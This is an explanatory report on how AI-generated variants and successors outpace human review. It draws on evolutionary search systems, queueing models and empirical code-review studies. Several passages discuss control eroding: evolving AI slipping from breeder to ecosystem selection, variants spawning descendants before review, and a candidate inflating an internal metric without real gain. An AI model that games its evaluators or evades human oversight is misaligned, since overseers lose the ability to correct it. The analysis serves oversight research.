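# When AI systems generate more variants and successors than people can review

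## What AI systems generate and what people are asked to check

Programs that improve other programs by trial and selection go back decades, under names such as genetic algorithms and evolutionary computation. Older methods mostly altered code at random, but since about 2023, newer ones have used a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text and code, to write a better version. The same technique works on AI systems themselves. A model can rewrite the instructions that another model follows, adjust how developers train it, or help build its successor. People still have to decide which changes to accept, and the changes can arrive faster than anyone can read them.

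A *variant* is an altered version of an existing program, agent or model. An agent is an LLM that calls tools and reads the results in a loop until it meets a stopping condition. A *candidate* is a variant proposed for adoption. The *generator* is the AI system, or group of agents, that produces candidates, and the *automated evaluator* is whatever ranks them without a person, such as a test suite, a benchmark or a scoring model. *Promotion* is the decision to put a candidate into use or to build on it. A *successor* is a promoted variant that replaces its parent or becomes the starting point for the next variants, and a *lineage* is a chain of successors from one starting system.

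### Generate, test, select

The loop is easiest to follow in FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system for finding mathematical constructions. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied it to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points with no three on a line in an n-dimensional grid that has three positions along each axis. Lines that wrap around the edges of the grid also count.

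A person writes a function that scores any proposed solution, and an initial program, which can be trivial. The system then runs unattended. In each round, it draws two programs from a database, favouring high scorers, puts them into a prompt in ascending order of score, and asks the LLM for the next version. It runs the new program and discards it if it exceeds its time or memory limit or returns something invalid. Otherwise, the system scores the program and adds it to the database. To keep the search from settling too early on one idea, the database holds several separate populations. The system periodically wipes the worse half of them and restarts each from a good program in the surviving half.

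Romera-Paredes and colleagues typically ran 15 samplers, which query the LLM, alongside 150 evaluators on cheap processors, and their results took on the order of a million samples. In eight dimensions, the search found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known. People came in at the end. On a related problem, the researchers read the winning program, noticed that it treated the coordinates symmetrically, and used that symmetry to improve on the search's result.

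AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, keeps this design and extends it to code in any programming language. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the LLM mutates some of the better programs in a population and an evaluator, which the user typically supplies, scores the results. Engineers have since applied AlphaEvolve to working infrastructure. For example, *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its use on code that computes on encrypted data using Google's AI chips.

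In both systems, the program that evolves is separate from the system that writes it. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) instead uses a coding agent that modifies its own source code. The design is based on Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) explain that the Darwin version requires evidence rather than proof. The system tests each modified agent on coding benchmarks and keeps modifications in an archive for later rounds, when a modified agent can write the next variant.

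A-Evolve-Training, a system from 2026, altered a model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Chen and colleagues report that it ran all of a 30-billion-parameter model's post-training, the stage after the main training in which developers shape skills and behaviour. For four rounds over several weeks, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the evaluations and chose what to keep, without human intervention. People had set the objective and the range of things it could try. The system scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came 8th of roughly 4,000. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, mention another recent system, AIDE², a research agent that repeatedly modifies its own code.

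### What a variant costs to make and to check

A mathematical function, an agent's source code and a retrained model make very different demands on a reviewer.

| What changes | What one variant takes to make | What a person can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | A model call and a test run | The changed lines and the test results |
| An agent's instructions, tools and memory | A few model calls and some trial runs | All of the text and code, though the effect appears only when the agent runs |
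| A fine-tuned model (an existing model trained further) | A training run on specialised processors | The data, the recipe and the model's behaviour; the weights are not readable as reasons |
| A fully trained model | The computing budget of a large laboratory | The same things, over a much wider range of behaviour |

Chen and colleagues hypothesize that differences in cost may explain why some research topics attract more papers. A study of models revising their own outputs needs only paid access to a model, a study of training loops needs processors, and frontier results in automated research need laboratory-scale computing. This pattern supports the ranking by production cost, but it is based on the costs of whole studies, so it doesn't show exactly what a single variant costs.

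Agent instructions can be hard to check even though anyone can open the file. Many agents now use "skills", documents that pair a written procedure with executable code. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark of attacks in which the written description and the code do different things, so a reviewer who reads only the description misses the attack. They also cite an experiment in which skills written by people raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 points, while skills written by LLMs gave no measurable gain. LLMs can therefore produce many plausible skills that do nothing, and reading them may not be enough to find that out.

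### Too many candidates, or one that is too hard

Two complaints about human oversight of AI output are easy to confuse. The first is that there are too many candidates to review in the hours available, even though a competent reviewer could judge any one of them. The second is that a candidate is so hard to judge that a reviewer with a free month still could not tell whether it is sound. Hiring more reviewers of the same skill eases the first problem but does almost nothing for the second.

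FunSearch generated a million programs, more than anyone could read, but nobody needed to read them because a computer could check the result. A cap set has no three points on a line. Any two points determine the third that would complete a line, so a computer can easily check the 512-point set by looking up the third point for each of its 130,816 pairs. If none of those points is in the set, it is a valid cap set and needs no further check of its validity.

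OpenAI's announcement of 8 September 2026 is nearer to the opposite case. Lo and Zhao recount that roughly 10,000 agents worked for about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and arrived at a proposed resolution. The agents tried a great many approaches along the way, but what reached the outside world was a single claim, and one that very few people are equipped to judge. The system then spent 17 hours writing the argument out in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. That takes over most of the reading. It leaves people to confirm that the formal statement says what the original problem asks, which is a much smaller job, though still one for an expert. (A theorem is not a successor to anything, so the case illustrates difficulty only.)

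Automated post-training has both problems. Yang's Stanford thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), shows that AI-driven search can cover more configurations of learning algorithms than researchers can explore by hand. Each trained configuration yields a model that a person can know only through its data, recipe and behaviour. Partway through the A-Evolve-Training run, candidates were setting record scores on the system's own development metric while their performance on the external target did not change. A reviewer given one of those candidates with only its internal score could have mistaken it for an improvement. The system detected the mismatch because it had an outside score to compare with, and from then on it treated gains on the misleading metric as evidence against a candidate.

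### Which steps need a person

Generation, testing, review and promotion are separate events, and we can't infer much about the others from a large count of one. AI systems can generate variants without human involvement. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent as self-evolving only if it decides when to change and what to modify without human approval of each step.

An automated test can check each candidate without a person, but someone has to write the test, and this can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months of effort working out what to ask for. They had to run the system and examine its results to discover hidden constraints in their own problems and reward schemes that steered the search towards valid answers. Much of the human labour in these projects goes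 into defining the problem in this way.

*Human review* means a person examining a candidate thoroughly enough that they could decide to reject it. Glancing at a score does not count. Neither does a report from an *automated reviewer*, an AI system that reads a candidate and lists its defects, though such a report may well help the person doing the review.

Promotion is harder to classify because it happens both when a system builds on a candidate and when a candidate is put into use. Whenever FunSearch puts a stored program into a new prompt, it promotes that program, by the definition above, without a person involved. A poor choice there wastes some computing time. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the same step selects the agent that will write the next round of candidates, so a defect can pass to later generations before anyone checks. Promotion into use comes later, and most developers still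 leave that decision to people. Chen and colleagues classify systems by the role people play. A person is *in* the loop when reviewing each change, *on* the loop when an automatic signal drives improvement while people audit outcomes and control deployment, and absent when the loop is closed. Nearly all the work they surveyed falls in the *on*-the-loop group.

People are therefore hard to replace when choosing what the evaluator measures and when deciding whether to promote a variant whose faults would reach users or its descendants. They can seldom review every candidate in between, and doing so would be pointless for something like a cap set.

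When promotion requires human review, candidates wait in a queue. *Review capacity* is the number of candidates that reviewers can examine to a stated depth in a given time, and the *backlog* is the set of candidates still waiting. A *candidate quota* limits how many candidates may be submitted for review in a given time. Tests and reviewers sometimes accept a flawed candidate, which is called a *false pass*. A *sign-off* is a named person's or body's recorded acceptance of responsibility for a promotion. It lasts until a *material change*, which is a change large enough that the earlier approval no longer covers the system.

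### The evaluator as the bottleneck

If people mostly see what an evaluator has let through, how much work remains for them depends on the quality of the evaluator. Chen and colleagues found that, in every branch of research they covered, systems improve only about as far as their check is reliable. Among the checks, they rank formal verifiers such as proof checkers first, because these accept nothing false relative to the stated specification. Running the code and testing it comes second; this is dependable but incomplete, since a wrong program can pass every test. Learned judges, which are models that score other models' work, come third, and a model's confidence in its own output comes last.

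Some of the experiments they gather directly support the bottom of the ranking. In one, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. New content per round fell by 55 per cent, and a single verification step at the third round restarted progress. Another experiment tested twelve leading models as judges of 1,099 research proposals drawn from submissions to a machine-learning conference. The models were consistently too optimistic, and the experimenters concluded that the models could not yet serve as a first filter on their own.

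The general claim has weaker support. Chen and colleagues call the link between strong checks and strong improvement a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. A single annotator classified the papers, about three quarters of which date from 2026, and the survey covers work inside the large laboratories only where they have published it. Chen and colleagues also note that the ranking compares checks only after someone has chosen a target, so a loop with an excellent check can keep getting better at answering a question that is no longer worth asking.

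### Breeding, and evolution without a breeder

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. Drawing on decades of experiments with digital organisms, they argue that even very simple replicators evolve to cheat, deceive and live off others in ecosystem conditions. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine all fit the breeder scenario.

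In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry likens AI development to the domestication of animals, in which people who can look ahead do the selecting and may prefer docile animals to aggressive ones. He thinks AI will stay domesticated for some time, but argues that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that breeding can go wrong even under human control. The more complex an AI system becomes, the more its breeders must judge it by its behaviour alone, and behavioural tests are poor at finding rare catastrophic failures. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's news release on the original article, adds that animal breeders selected for traits that left their control intact, whereas AI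 developers select for cognitive ability, which may weaken their control.

Boudry's argument is strongest where a person looks at what the selection has produced. In FunSearch, people exercised foresight when they wrote the scoring function, which the loop then applied about a million times unattended. This was enough for cap sets because the score captured everything the researchers wanted from the search, but no benchmark captures everything people want from a successor agent. People still have the control at the centre of the model in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026). They cannot determine which descendants an AI system proposes, but they can decide which ones to run while they hold the computing resources. Someone who has seen only the score can still make that decision, but it adds very little to the evaluator's result.

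It is also not obvious from outside when people have stopped directing a system's evolution. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between evolution that people direct and evolution that they don't, but doubt that regulators can use it as it stands. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" with measurable thresholds, applied to both the model and the whole agentic system around it.

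## Why candidates arrive faster than reviewers can check them

In queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, the behavior of a backlog of candidates depends mostly on two rates. The arrival rate, λ, is the average number of candidates that reach reviewers each day. The review rate, μ, or review capacity, is the average number that reviewers can examine each day at their chosen depth.

### One reviewer's queue

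Little's *A Proof for the Queuing Formula* (1961) proved what is now called Little's law. In a queue that has settled into a steady state, L = λW, where L is the average number of items in the system, λ is the average rate at which they arrive, and W is the average time each one spends there. The law holds for almost any pattern of arrivals and reviews.

In the simplest model for working out W, candidates arrive independently at random moments, a single reviewer takes them in turn, and review times vary randomly around their average. The mean time from arrival to verdict is then 1/(μ − λ).

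Suppose the reviewer can examine 10 candidates a day. If 8 arrive each day, a candidate gets its verdict after half a day on average, and by Little's law an average of 4 are waiting or under review. If 9.5 arrive each day, less than a fifth more, the average time rises to two days and the average number waiting or under review to 19. The delay grows so much because random arrivals come in clusters, and a reviewer with only 5 per cent of the day free takes a long time to clear a cluster.

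If 12 arrive each day, the queue never stabilizes and the formula no longer applies. *AI Space Physics* (2026) calculates tomorrow's backlog as today's backlog plus arrivals minus reviews, with a minimum of zero. Here the backlog grows by two a day, so after 250 working days, 500 candidates are waiting and a new one faces a wait of 50 days. Even 10 arrivals a day would be too many, because the reviewer would have no spare capacity to make up for hours with nothing to read.

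Overload depends only on how fast candidates arrive relative to how fast reviewers can check them, so very few candidates can overload a laboratory. If its team needs two weeks to examine a retrained model thoroughly, one new model a week is twice what the team can handle.

The simple model also assumes that a candidate is finished once the reviewer accepts it. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, let some errors escape review and return to the same people as repair work. In their example, a person takes an hour on average to do a task unaided. With an AI draft, the person spends half an hour checking, but 15 per cent of drafts contain an error that slips through and takes over two hours to fix. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, yet the queue can get longer because one long repair delays every task behind it. If one task arrives every two hours, the average wait by their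 formula is 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. AI shortens the wait only above about 0.76 tasks an hour, when people working unaided are close to overload. Bartolucci and Vivo chose these numbers to show the mechanism and did not measure them in a workplace.

### Why the two rates move apart

A developer who wants twice as many variants can run twice as many copies of the generator. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) compares AI tools that search for faster computer systems to a virtually unbounded number of assistants, and notes that people often stop after a breakthrough, while a program can keep testing small variations. Fortune (2026) reports that engineers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts the number of saved code changes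 on GitHub at about one billion in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. Many of those changes never needed a reviewer, so the figures are a better measure of growth in production than of reviewers' workload.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, express the difference as two costs:

- cost to automate a task = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)
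- cost to verify the result = expert's wage × time until the truth is known ÷ expert's experience

Doubling the computing power halves the time needed to generate candidates but doesn't change the time people need to check them. Experienced reviewers check faster because they can often foresee a result without waiting for it, but they also charge more. If their wages rise faster than their speed, verification costs more even though it takes less time.

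Catalini and colleagues assumed their equations rather than estimating them from data. Part of their conclusion also follows from their definitions. Once a machine can run a check, such as a unit test (a small automatic test of one piece of code), they count it as execution rather than verification. "Verification" therefore covers only the checks that computing power has not yet made cheap. The model gives good reason to expect that these checks will stay expensive, but it can't be used to predict how much checking will remain.

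The time needed to check a candidate varies enormously. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds. *TextBO* (Kang and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) gives cases in which software proposes candidates quickly but a reliable verdict requires a physical or real-world test: a predicted protein structure needs laboratory work, a chip layout needs fabrication, and an advertisement needs days or weeks of exposure to customers. AI research has the same difficulty, and extra reading would not shorten the wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists, among the obstacles to faster progress, the long time it takes to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

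*NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of discovery by AI, analyzes a fixed budget that has to pay for both generating and checking candidates. Suppose generating a candidate costs $1, checking it costs $99, and the budget is $10,000. The budget covers 100 candidates, and would cover only 101 if generation were free. When checking makes up nearly all of the cost, the rate of discovery depends almost entirely on how much checking the budget can buy.

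Automated checks are cheaper than human reviewers, but they aren't free. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) measured the cost of having a model check every step that a coding agent takes. When the agent's own model did the checking, a run cost 3.0 to 3.9 times as much as an unchecked one. With a small model running locally as the checker, it cost 2.1 to 2.3 times as much.

Reviewing many candidates can also take more work than reviewing each one separately. If developers intend to combine ten code changes, any two may conflict, so reviewers have 45 pairs to consider. With twenty changes, they have 190. *BulkPR-Bench* (2026) gave AI agents queues of interacting changes from 18 software projects and asked them to decide which to accept and in what order. Only 8 of 324 runs completed a queue exactly. This extra work applies to variants that will be merged. When only one of several rival versions of a model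 can replace the parent, reviewers need to compare the versions but don't need to check whether they work together.

### How review limits the speed of the whole process

Amdahl's law, which comes from the design of computers with many processors, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a job. If a share p of the work becomes N times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

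times faster. Take a change that needs 30 hours of writing and testing and 10 hours of human review, so that p is 0.75. If AI makes the writing and testing ten times faster, the job takes 3 + 10 = 13 hours instead of 40, a speed-up of 3.1. Making them a hundred times faster raises this to 3.9, and no generator, however fast, can get it to 4. By contrast, halving the review time after the tenfold improvement would bring the job down to 8 hours, a speed-up of 5.

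According to The Next Web, Anthropic says that human code review has become the constraint as Claude writes more code, and calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

Amdahl's law understates the delay from review when a system produces many candidates, because it assumes a job of fixed size. A developer with a faster generator usually makes more variants. The 30 hours that once produced one candidate now produce ten, and those ten need 100 hours of review. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out that the law also assumes a fixed split between the two kinds of work. This can make it overstate the delay, because if developers find a reliable automatic check for part of the review, that part moves into the share that computing power can speed up.

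*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI agents, argues that some human work would remain even with perfect automatic checking. A person would still have to specify what a correct result would be, and this effort grows with the amount of new material in the task.

### What an overloaded organisation can do

A queue stays under control only if

candidates sent for review per day × hours per review < reviewer hours per day.

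If 12 candidates arrive each day and each takes 48 minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 9.6 hours, but a single reviewer works only eight. An organisation has five options: it can adopt some candidates without review, refuse to take some in, shorten each review, add reviewer hours, or let people wait for reviews.

| Option | In the example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let the backlog grow | Two more candidates wait each day | A verdict may arrive after the system has moved on to a different parent |
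| Review less deeply | Cutting each review to 34 minutes brings the mean time back to half a day | More false passes |
| Review a smaller share | The reviewer examines 8, and 4 go into use unexamined | Nobody has looked at a third of what is in use |
| Add capacity | A second, equally fast reviewer cuts the mean time to about a sixth of a day | Salaries, and years of training |
| Admit fewer candidates | The generator submits 8, and the other 4 are neither reviewed nor used | Some good candidates are lost |

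Congestion pushes reviewers towards shallower and rarer checks even when nobody decides on that as a policy. Bartolucci and Vivo model a reviewer who glances at each draft, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and examines it only if that probability exceeds a threshold:

threshold = θ / (κK)

Here θ is the loss caused by the delay that an hour of review imposes on the rest of the queue, κ is how quickly review finds errors, and K is the loss if an error escapes. A busier queue raises θ, so more drafts pass unread, and those above the threshold get less time. In one simulation, Bartolucci and Vivo kept the arrival rate the same but made risky drafts more common, and the threshold rose from about 11 to 33 per cent. A draft with a 30 per cent chance of containing an error would be examined before the change but pass unread after it.

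This reviewer is choosing sensibly in a bad situation. The formula also shows when more care is justified. If an escaped error causes ten times the loss, and the loss from delay stays the same, the threshold falls to a tenth of what it was. A defect that passes from a successor to its descendants could easily cause that much loss. But the reviewer will take more care only if someone makes that loss count in the decision, and the person under pressure to clear the queue may never suffer the consequences.

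*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) observes that companies often budget for AI licences before they budget for checking the output, and compares this to adding machines at the start of a factory line without adding inspectors at the end. Since companies can't hire reviewers without limit, it expects them to automate the low-risk checks and keep human attention for the high-risk ones. Reviewers may also become harder to hire over time. Catalini and colleagues argue that people become expert reviewers by doing routine work first, and that automating junior jobs removes this training for the next generation.

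AI can also add review capacity. Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed code change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Whether this relieves human reviewers depends on the total human time each item takes, including repairs. In Bartolucci and Vivo's illustration, that total falls by 15 per cent, which would let the same team handle at most 18 per cent more items. A team facing eight times as many candidates would need to cut the human time spent on each by seven-eighths to keep its workload the same.

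### The bottleneck as a brake

There is a reasonable case for leaving the bottleneck alone. If no candidate can go into use without review, reviewers set the pace of adoption however many variants the generator makes. With μ = 10, at most 10 candidates a day can be adopted, whether 12 or 12,000 arrive. The surplus wastes computing time but does no harm sitting in a database. It may even help, since reviewers can choose the most promising candidates to examine. On this view, a long backlog is a sign that the control is working, and trying to clear it faster would weaken one of the few things that keep AI development at human speed.

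The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that nothing is deployed without review. Catalini and colleagues reject that assumption, arguing that firms will deploy unverified output because they get the benefit at once while much of the risk falls on others. Their argument is theoretical, but at least one company has behaved this way. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that the share of code changes receiving any human review fell at the company in its study, which eventually sent some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

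A candidate can also influence later ones while it waits for review. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent in the archive can write new variants before anybody has examined it. If people review only what goes into use, the system keeps producing new generations while they read, and the next candidate they see may be the fiftieth descendant of the last one they approved. Review then slows deployment but not the search. To slow the search as well, developers would have to require approval before a variant becomes a parent, and most systems now in use don't work that way.

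Even a review queue that no candidate can bypass is a crude control. Unless someone sorts the candidates first, it delays a repair to a safety fault as long as it delays a risky new capability. It also causes delays whenever output exceeds what staff can review, whether or not caution is needed then. The alternative is to slow down deliberately. In the same essay that described its review constraint, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI work, Scientific American reported. A company can want that ability while still working to remove its own review bottleneck.

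### Review in a model of recursive improvement

A model from September 2026 helps to separate what a slow review can prevent from what it can only postpone. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks when an improvement in AI research ability leads to further improvements that are larger in turn. He defines a reproduction number, similar to the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

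R = χa / σ

The gain a is how strongly better AI would raise the productivity of later research if nothing limited it. The hardening rate σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The closure χ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the potential gain that reaches a successor after evaluation, integration and training. The effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

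Human review affects χ, the share of the potential gain that reaches successors. Burtsev notes that review, experimental capacity and secure computing can each become a limit as research output rises, so χ may fall as the system gets busier. With a = 3 and σ = 2, the starting values in one of his scenarios, a χ of 80 per cent gives an R of 1.2, and improvements amplify. If overloaded review reduces χ to 50 per cent, R falls to 0.75 and improvements no longer amplify.

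Burtsev uses τ for the delay between an improvement and its return as better research, and shows that, for very high research output, the rate of amplification approaches ln(R)/τ. With R = 1.2, lengthening the cycle from six months to a year halves that rate from about 36 to 18 per cent a year, but R stays at 1.2. A review queue that eventually adopts every improvement therefore slows amplification but does not lower R. The queue lowers R only if improvements are lost, because reviewers reject them or they go out of date in the backlog.

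How much gain is lost also depends on which candidates are left waiting. If reviewers can spot the best candidates and review them first, they might examine only a tenth of the total and still let through most of the improvement, so χ can stay high while the backlog grows. χ measures only how much research gain gets through, not whether the successors are safe, so a review that accepted everything after a glance would score very well.

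The model has not been tested on any of this, and Burtsev says existing evidence does not separately identify a, χ or σ. In his simulations, χ rises towards 1 as AI becomes more capable, so they leave out the overloaded reviewers that his text allows for. The simulations do show that considerable acceleration is possible with R below 1. In the scenario where R never reaches 1, AI feedback still brings forward his illustrative threshold for artificial general intelligence by 2.7 years and the threshold for superintelligence by about 22 years.

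Review also has to slow development at more than one laboratory. Burtsev extends the model to several laboratories that learn from each other and finds that the group can amplify improvements even when each member's own R is below 1. A laboratory with strict review can slow its own production of successors, but it will still benefit from, and compete with, work that others checked less carefully.

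Economists disagree about how long human work will remain a limit. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the answer depends on how complementary the inputs are, that is, how much research suffers when computing power grows and human labour does not. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks as technology advances, though by assumption it never reaches zero. If review is one of the tasks that machines become able to do, the need for human reviewers will hold AI systems back less as those systems improve. Keeping that limit would then require a rule that people must review certain promotions even after a machine could do the job.

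## What happened to human review when output rose

Since 2025, AI has increased the amount of code that software companies have to review, and researchers have measured how the companies responded. Most of the evidence comes from counting *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that wait for approval before someone merges them (adds them to the main code).

### A company that set out to double its output

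*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by Hao He and colleagues, studies a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit engineers' use of AI tools. The researchers obtained company records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

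To estimate how much AI raised output, the researchers used a staggered difference-in-differences design, since developers started using AI in different months. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after the start, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. This removes effects shared by everybody, such as those of a holiday or the target itself. It can't correct for other changes in how a developer worked that began in the same month as their AI use, and the tools were not assigned at random.

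The researchers' preferred estimate is that a developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and that the gain grew with use to about 46 per cent by April 2026. The raw average rose more, from 21 to 44 pull requests a month, partly because of company-wide changes that the estimate excludes. Other versions of the calculation put the average effect of adoption between 14 and 42 per cent, so it is more certain that output rose than by how much.

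The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The last two columns below give rough counts, found by applying the reported shares to totals of 100 pull requests in early 2025 and about 310 by the end.

| What a pull request received | Share before | Share at the end | Out of 100 before | Out of 310 at the end |
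|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore reviewing more changes in total, though a smaller share of them. The number of changes that nobody looked at still grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may approve a change silently because they read it carefully and found nothing wrong, but they can also do so after barely looking at it. If reviewers had read all the extra changes as closely as before, we would expect them to have commented on more pull requests.

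Before the surge, the company finished nine in ten of the pull requests that received written comments within about 63 hours. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests together, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more changes bypassed close review.

These review trends are descriptive. For output, the researchers could compare developers with colleagues in the same month, but for review they had only one system to observe and no second company to show what would have happened without AI. Tools, models and approval rules also changed during the period. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those the company had labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the others. The fall in coverage therefore doesn't seem to come from reviewers ignoring AI's work in particular.

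### Whether the code got worse

Hao He and colleagues looked for a rise in reverts, the pull requests that undo earlier ones, and found that they fell slightly as a share of the total. Reverts should have risen if reviewers had been catching serious faults and then stopped.

They also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-labelled change than after merging other changes. But they were also more likely to open a new feature, by nearly the same margin, so their extra work was not mainly repairs.

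This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and anyone who quotes the fall in review coverage should quote it too. But it covers only some kinds of damage. A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and undoes the change instead of fixing it. The repair test covered only fixes by the same author in the same repository over the next one and two weeks, so it would miss a repair made by a colleague or a month later. It also didn't show whether a fix touched the code the earlier change had added. Neither measure captures outages, or code that works now but will be hard to modify later. The company may also have used AI for its safer changes.

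In the same data, developers at April 2026 levels of AI use opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They may have been clearing a backlog of old faults, which would be a benefit, or repairing new ones. The researchers could not tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker.

Reverts may have stayed flat despite thinner review because the lost reviews were not catching much. Even before the surge, people approved half of all pull requests without comment. Or the automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, which depends on how well they find defects. Either explanation would be reassuring, but the study may also have ended before the faults appeared.

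### Slower review at 700 companies

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied a much larger group of companies and found a different response. They used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering work. The sample covers more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*. They also used a difference-in-differences design, comparing companies before and after they adopted AI agents that write and submit code from a prompt.

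After adoption, lines of code rose by 30 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent. To measure finished software, Chen and Stratton looked at how quickly companies closed tickets for tasks and major features in programs such as Jira. They found no statistically significant change in that rate, and no change in ticket size or complexity that could have hidden one.

TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49 per cent, from 7.03 days to 10.48. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled, and reviewers left 35 per cent more comments on each pull request. Companies also raised the share of employees who review code by 14 per cent.

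Little's law gives a rough estimate of the resulting backlog. If pull requests arrive 23 per cent faster and each stays open 49 per cent longer, the number open at any moment rises by 83 per cent (1.23 × 1.49 = 1.83). This calculation treats both averages as describing one company with a stable queue, so the true figure could be quite different, but it shows how a modest increase in submissions can nearly double a team's unfinished work.

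These companies also continued to rely mainly on people for review. By March 2026, 80 per cent of them used some kind of AI review, but AI left only 23.3 per cent of review comments, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. At the company that Hao He and colleagues studied, AI reviewed 84 per cent of pull requests. That company handled a tripling of volume mainly by reviewing a smaller share and commenting on less of it. The average company in the Harvard sample had a much smaller increase. It used more reviewers, and waits grew longer.

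The near doubling in returned pull requests suggests that much of the delay came from faulty code going back for correction, so longer reviews don't necessarily mean that reviewers were short of time. More reviewers would shorten the wait for a first reading, but they wouldn't reduce the number of corrections. Chen and Stratton say that the bottleneck could shrink if AI writes better code, though Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) notes that their data don't yet show this. They recommend investing in review capacity as well as code production, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*.

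An earlier version of the study covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies and also found no significant increase in features shipped. The slowdown seems to be a newer finding. When Jellyfish described the earlier version, it said pull requests in its own data were moving faster. It suggested that features had not increased significantly because companies may have been using AI mostly on low-risk maintenance, or because teams may have been waiting for decisions about what to build. If either explanation is right, faster review alone would not have produced many more features.

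### Why one company shipped more and the others did not

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether AI helped companies deliver more. Hao He and colleagues counted pull requests, most of which the company later merged, while Chen and Stratton counted closed tickets. In MIT Sloan's six stages of software development, merging a change is fifth and releasing a finished product is last. A team can merge twice as many changes without finishing more products if each product now takes more changes, or if the extra changes wait for something else. Hao He's study also found that pull requests with titles describing new features roughly doubled, but a title doesn't show whether users received the feature.

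The companies were also in different positions. One had generous budgets, many new repositories and managers who wanted more merged pull requests. Its gains built up over months, reaching a doubling in the event study only nine months after a developer first used AI. The Harvard estimate averages over hundreds of companies, many of which had adopted agents recently. By the end of the study, 95 per cent of them had adopted agents, which left few for comparison. The estimate is not statistically significant, but it is compatible with a modest increase and doesn't prove that output stayed the same.

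The number of changes merged depends partly on how strict review is. When a company approves some changes automatically, more of them reach the main code even if they are no better than before. The merge count then reflects the approval policy as well as the work, which is a particular problem when the company uses that count as its own target.

A third study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), measured several stages of software production by combining public GitHub data with internal Microsoft records. Coding activity rose by up to 180 per cent with the most autonomous tools, but software releases rose by only about 30 per cent. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise. Public releases leave out software that companies write for themselves, and code can take months to reach a release, so some of the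 extra code may be used privately or released later.

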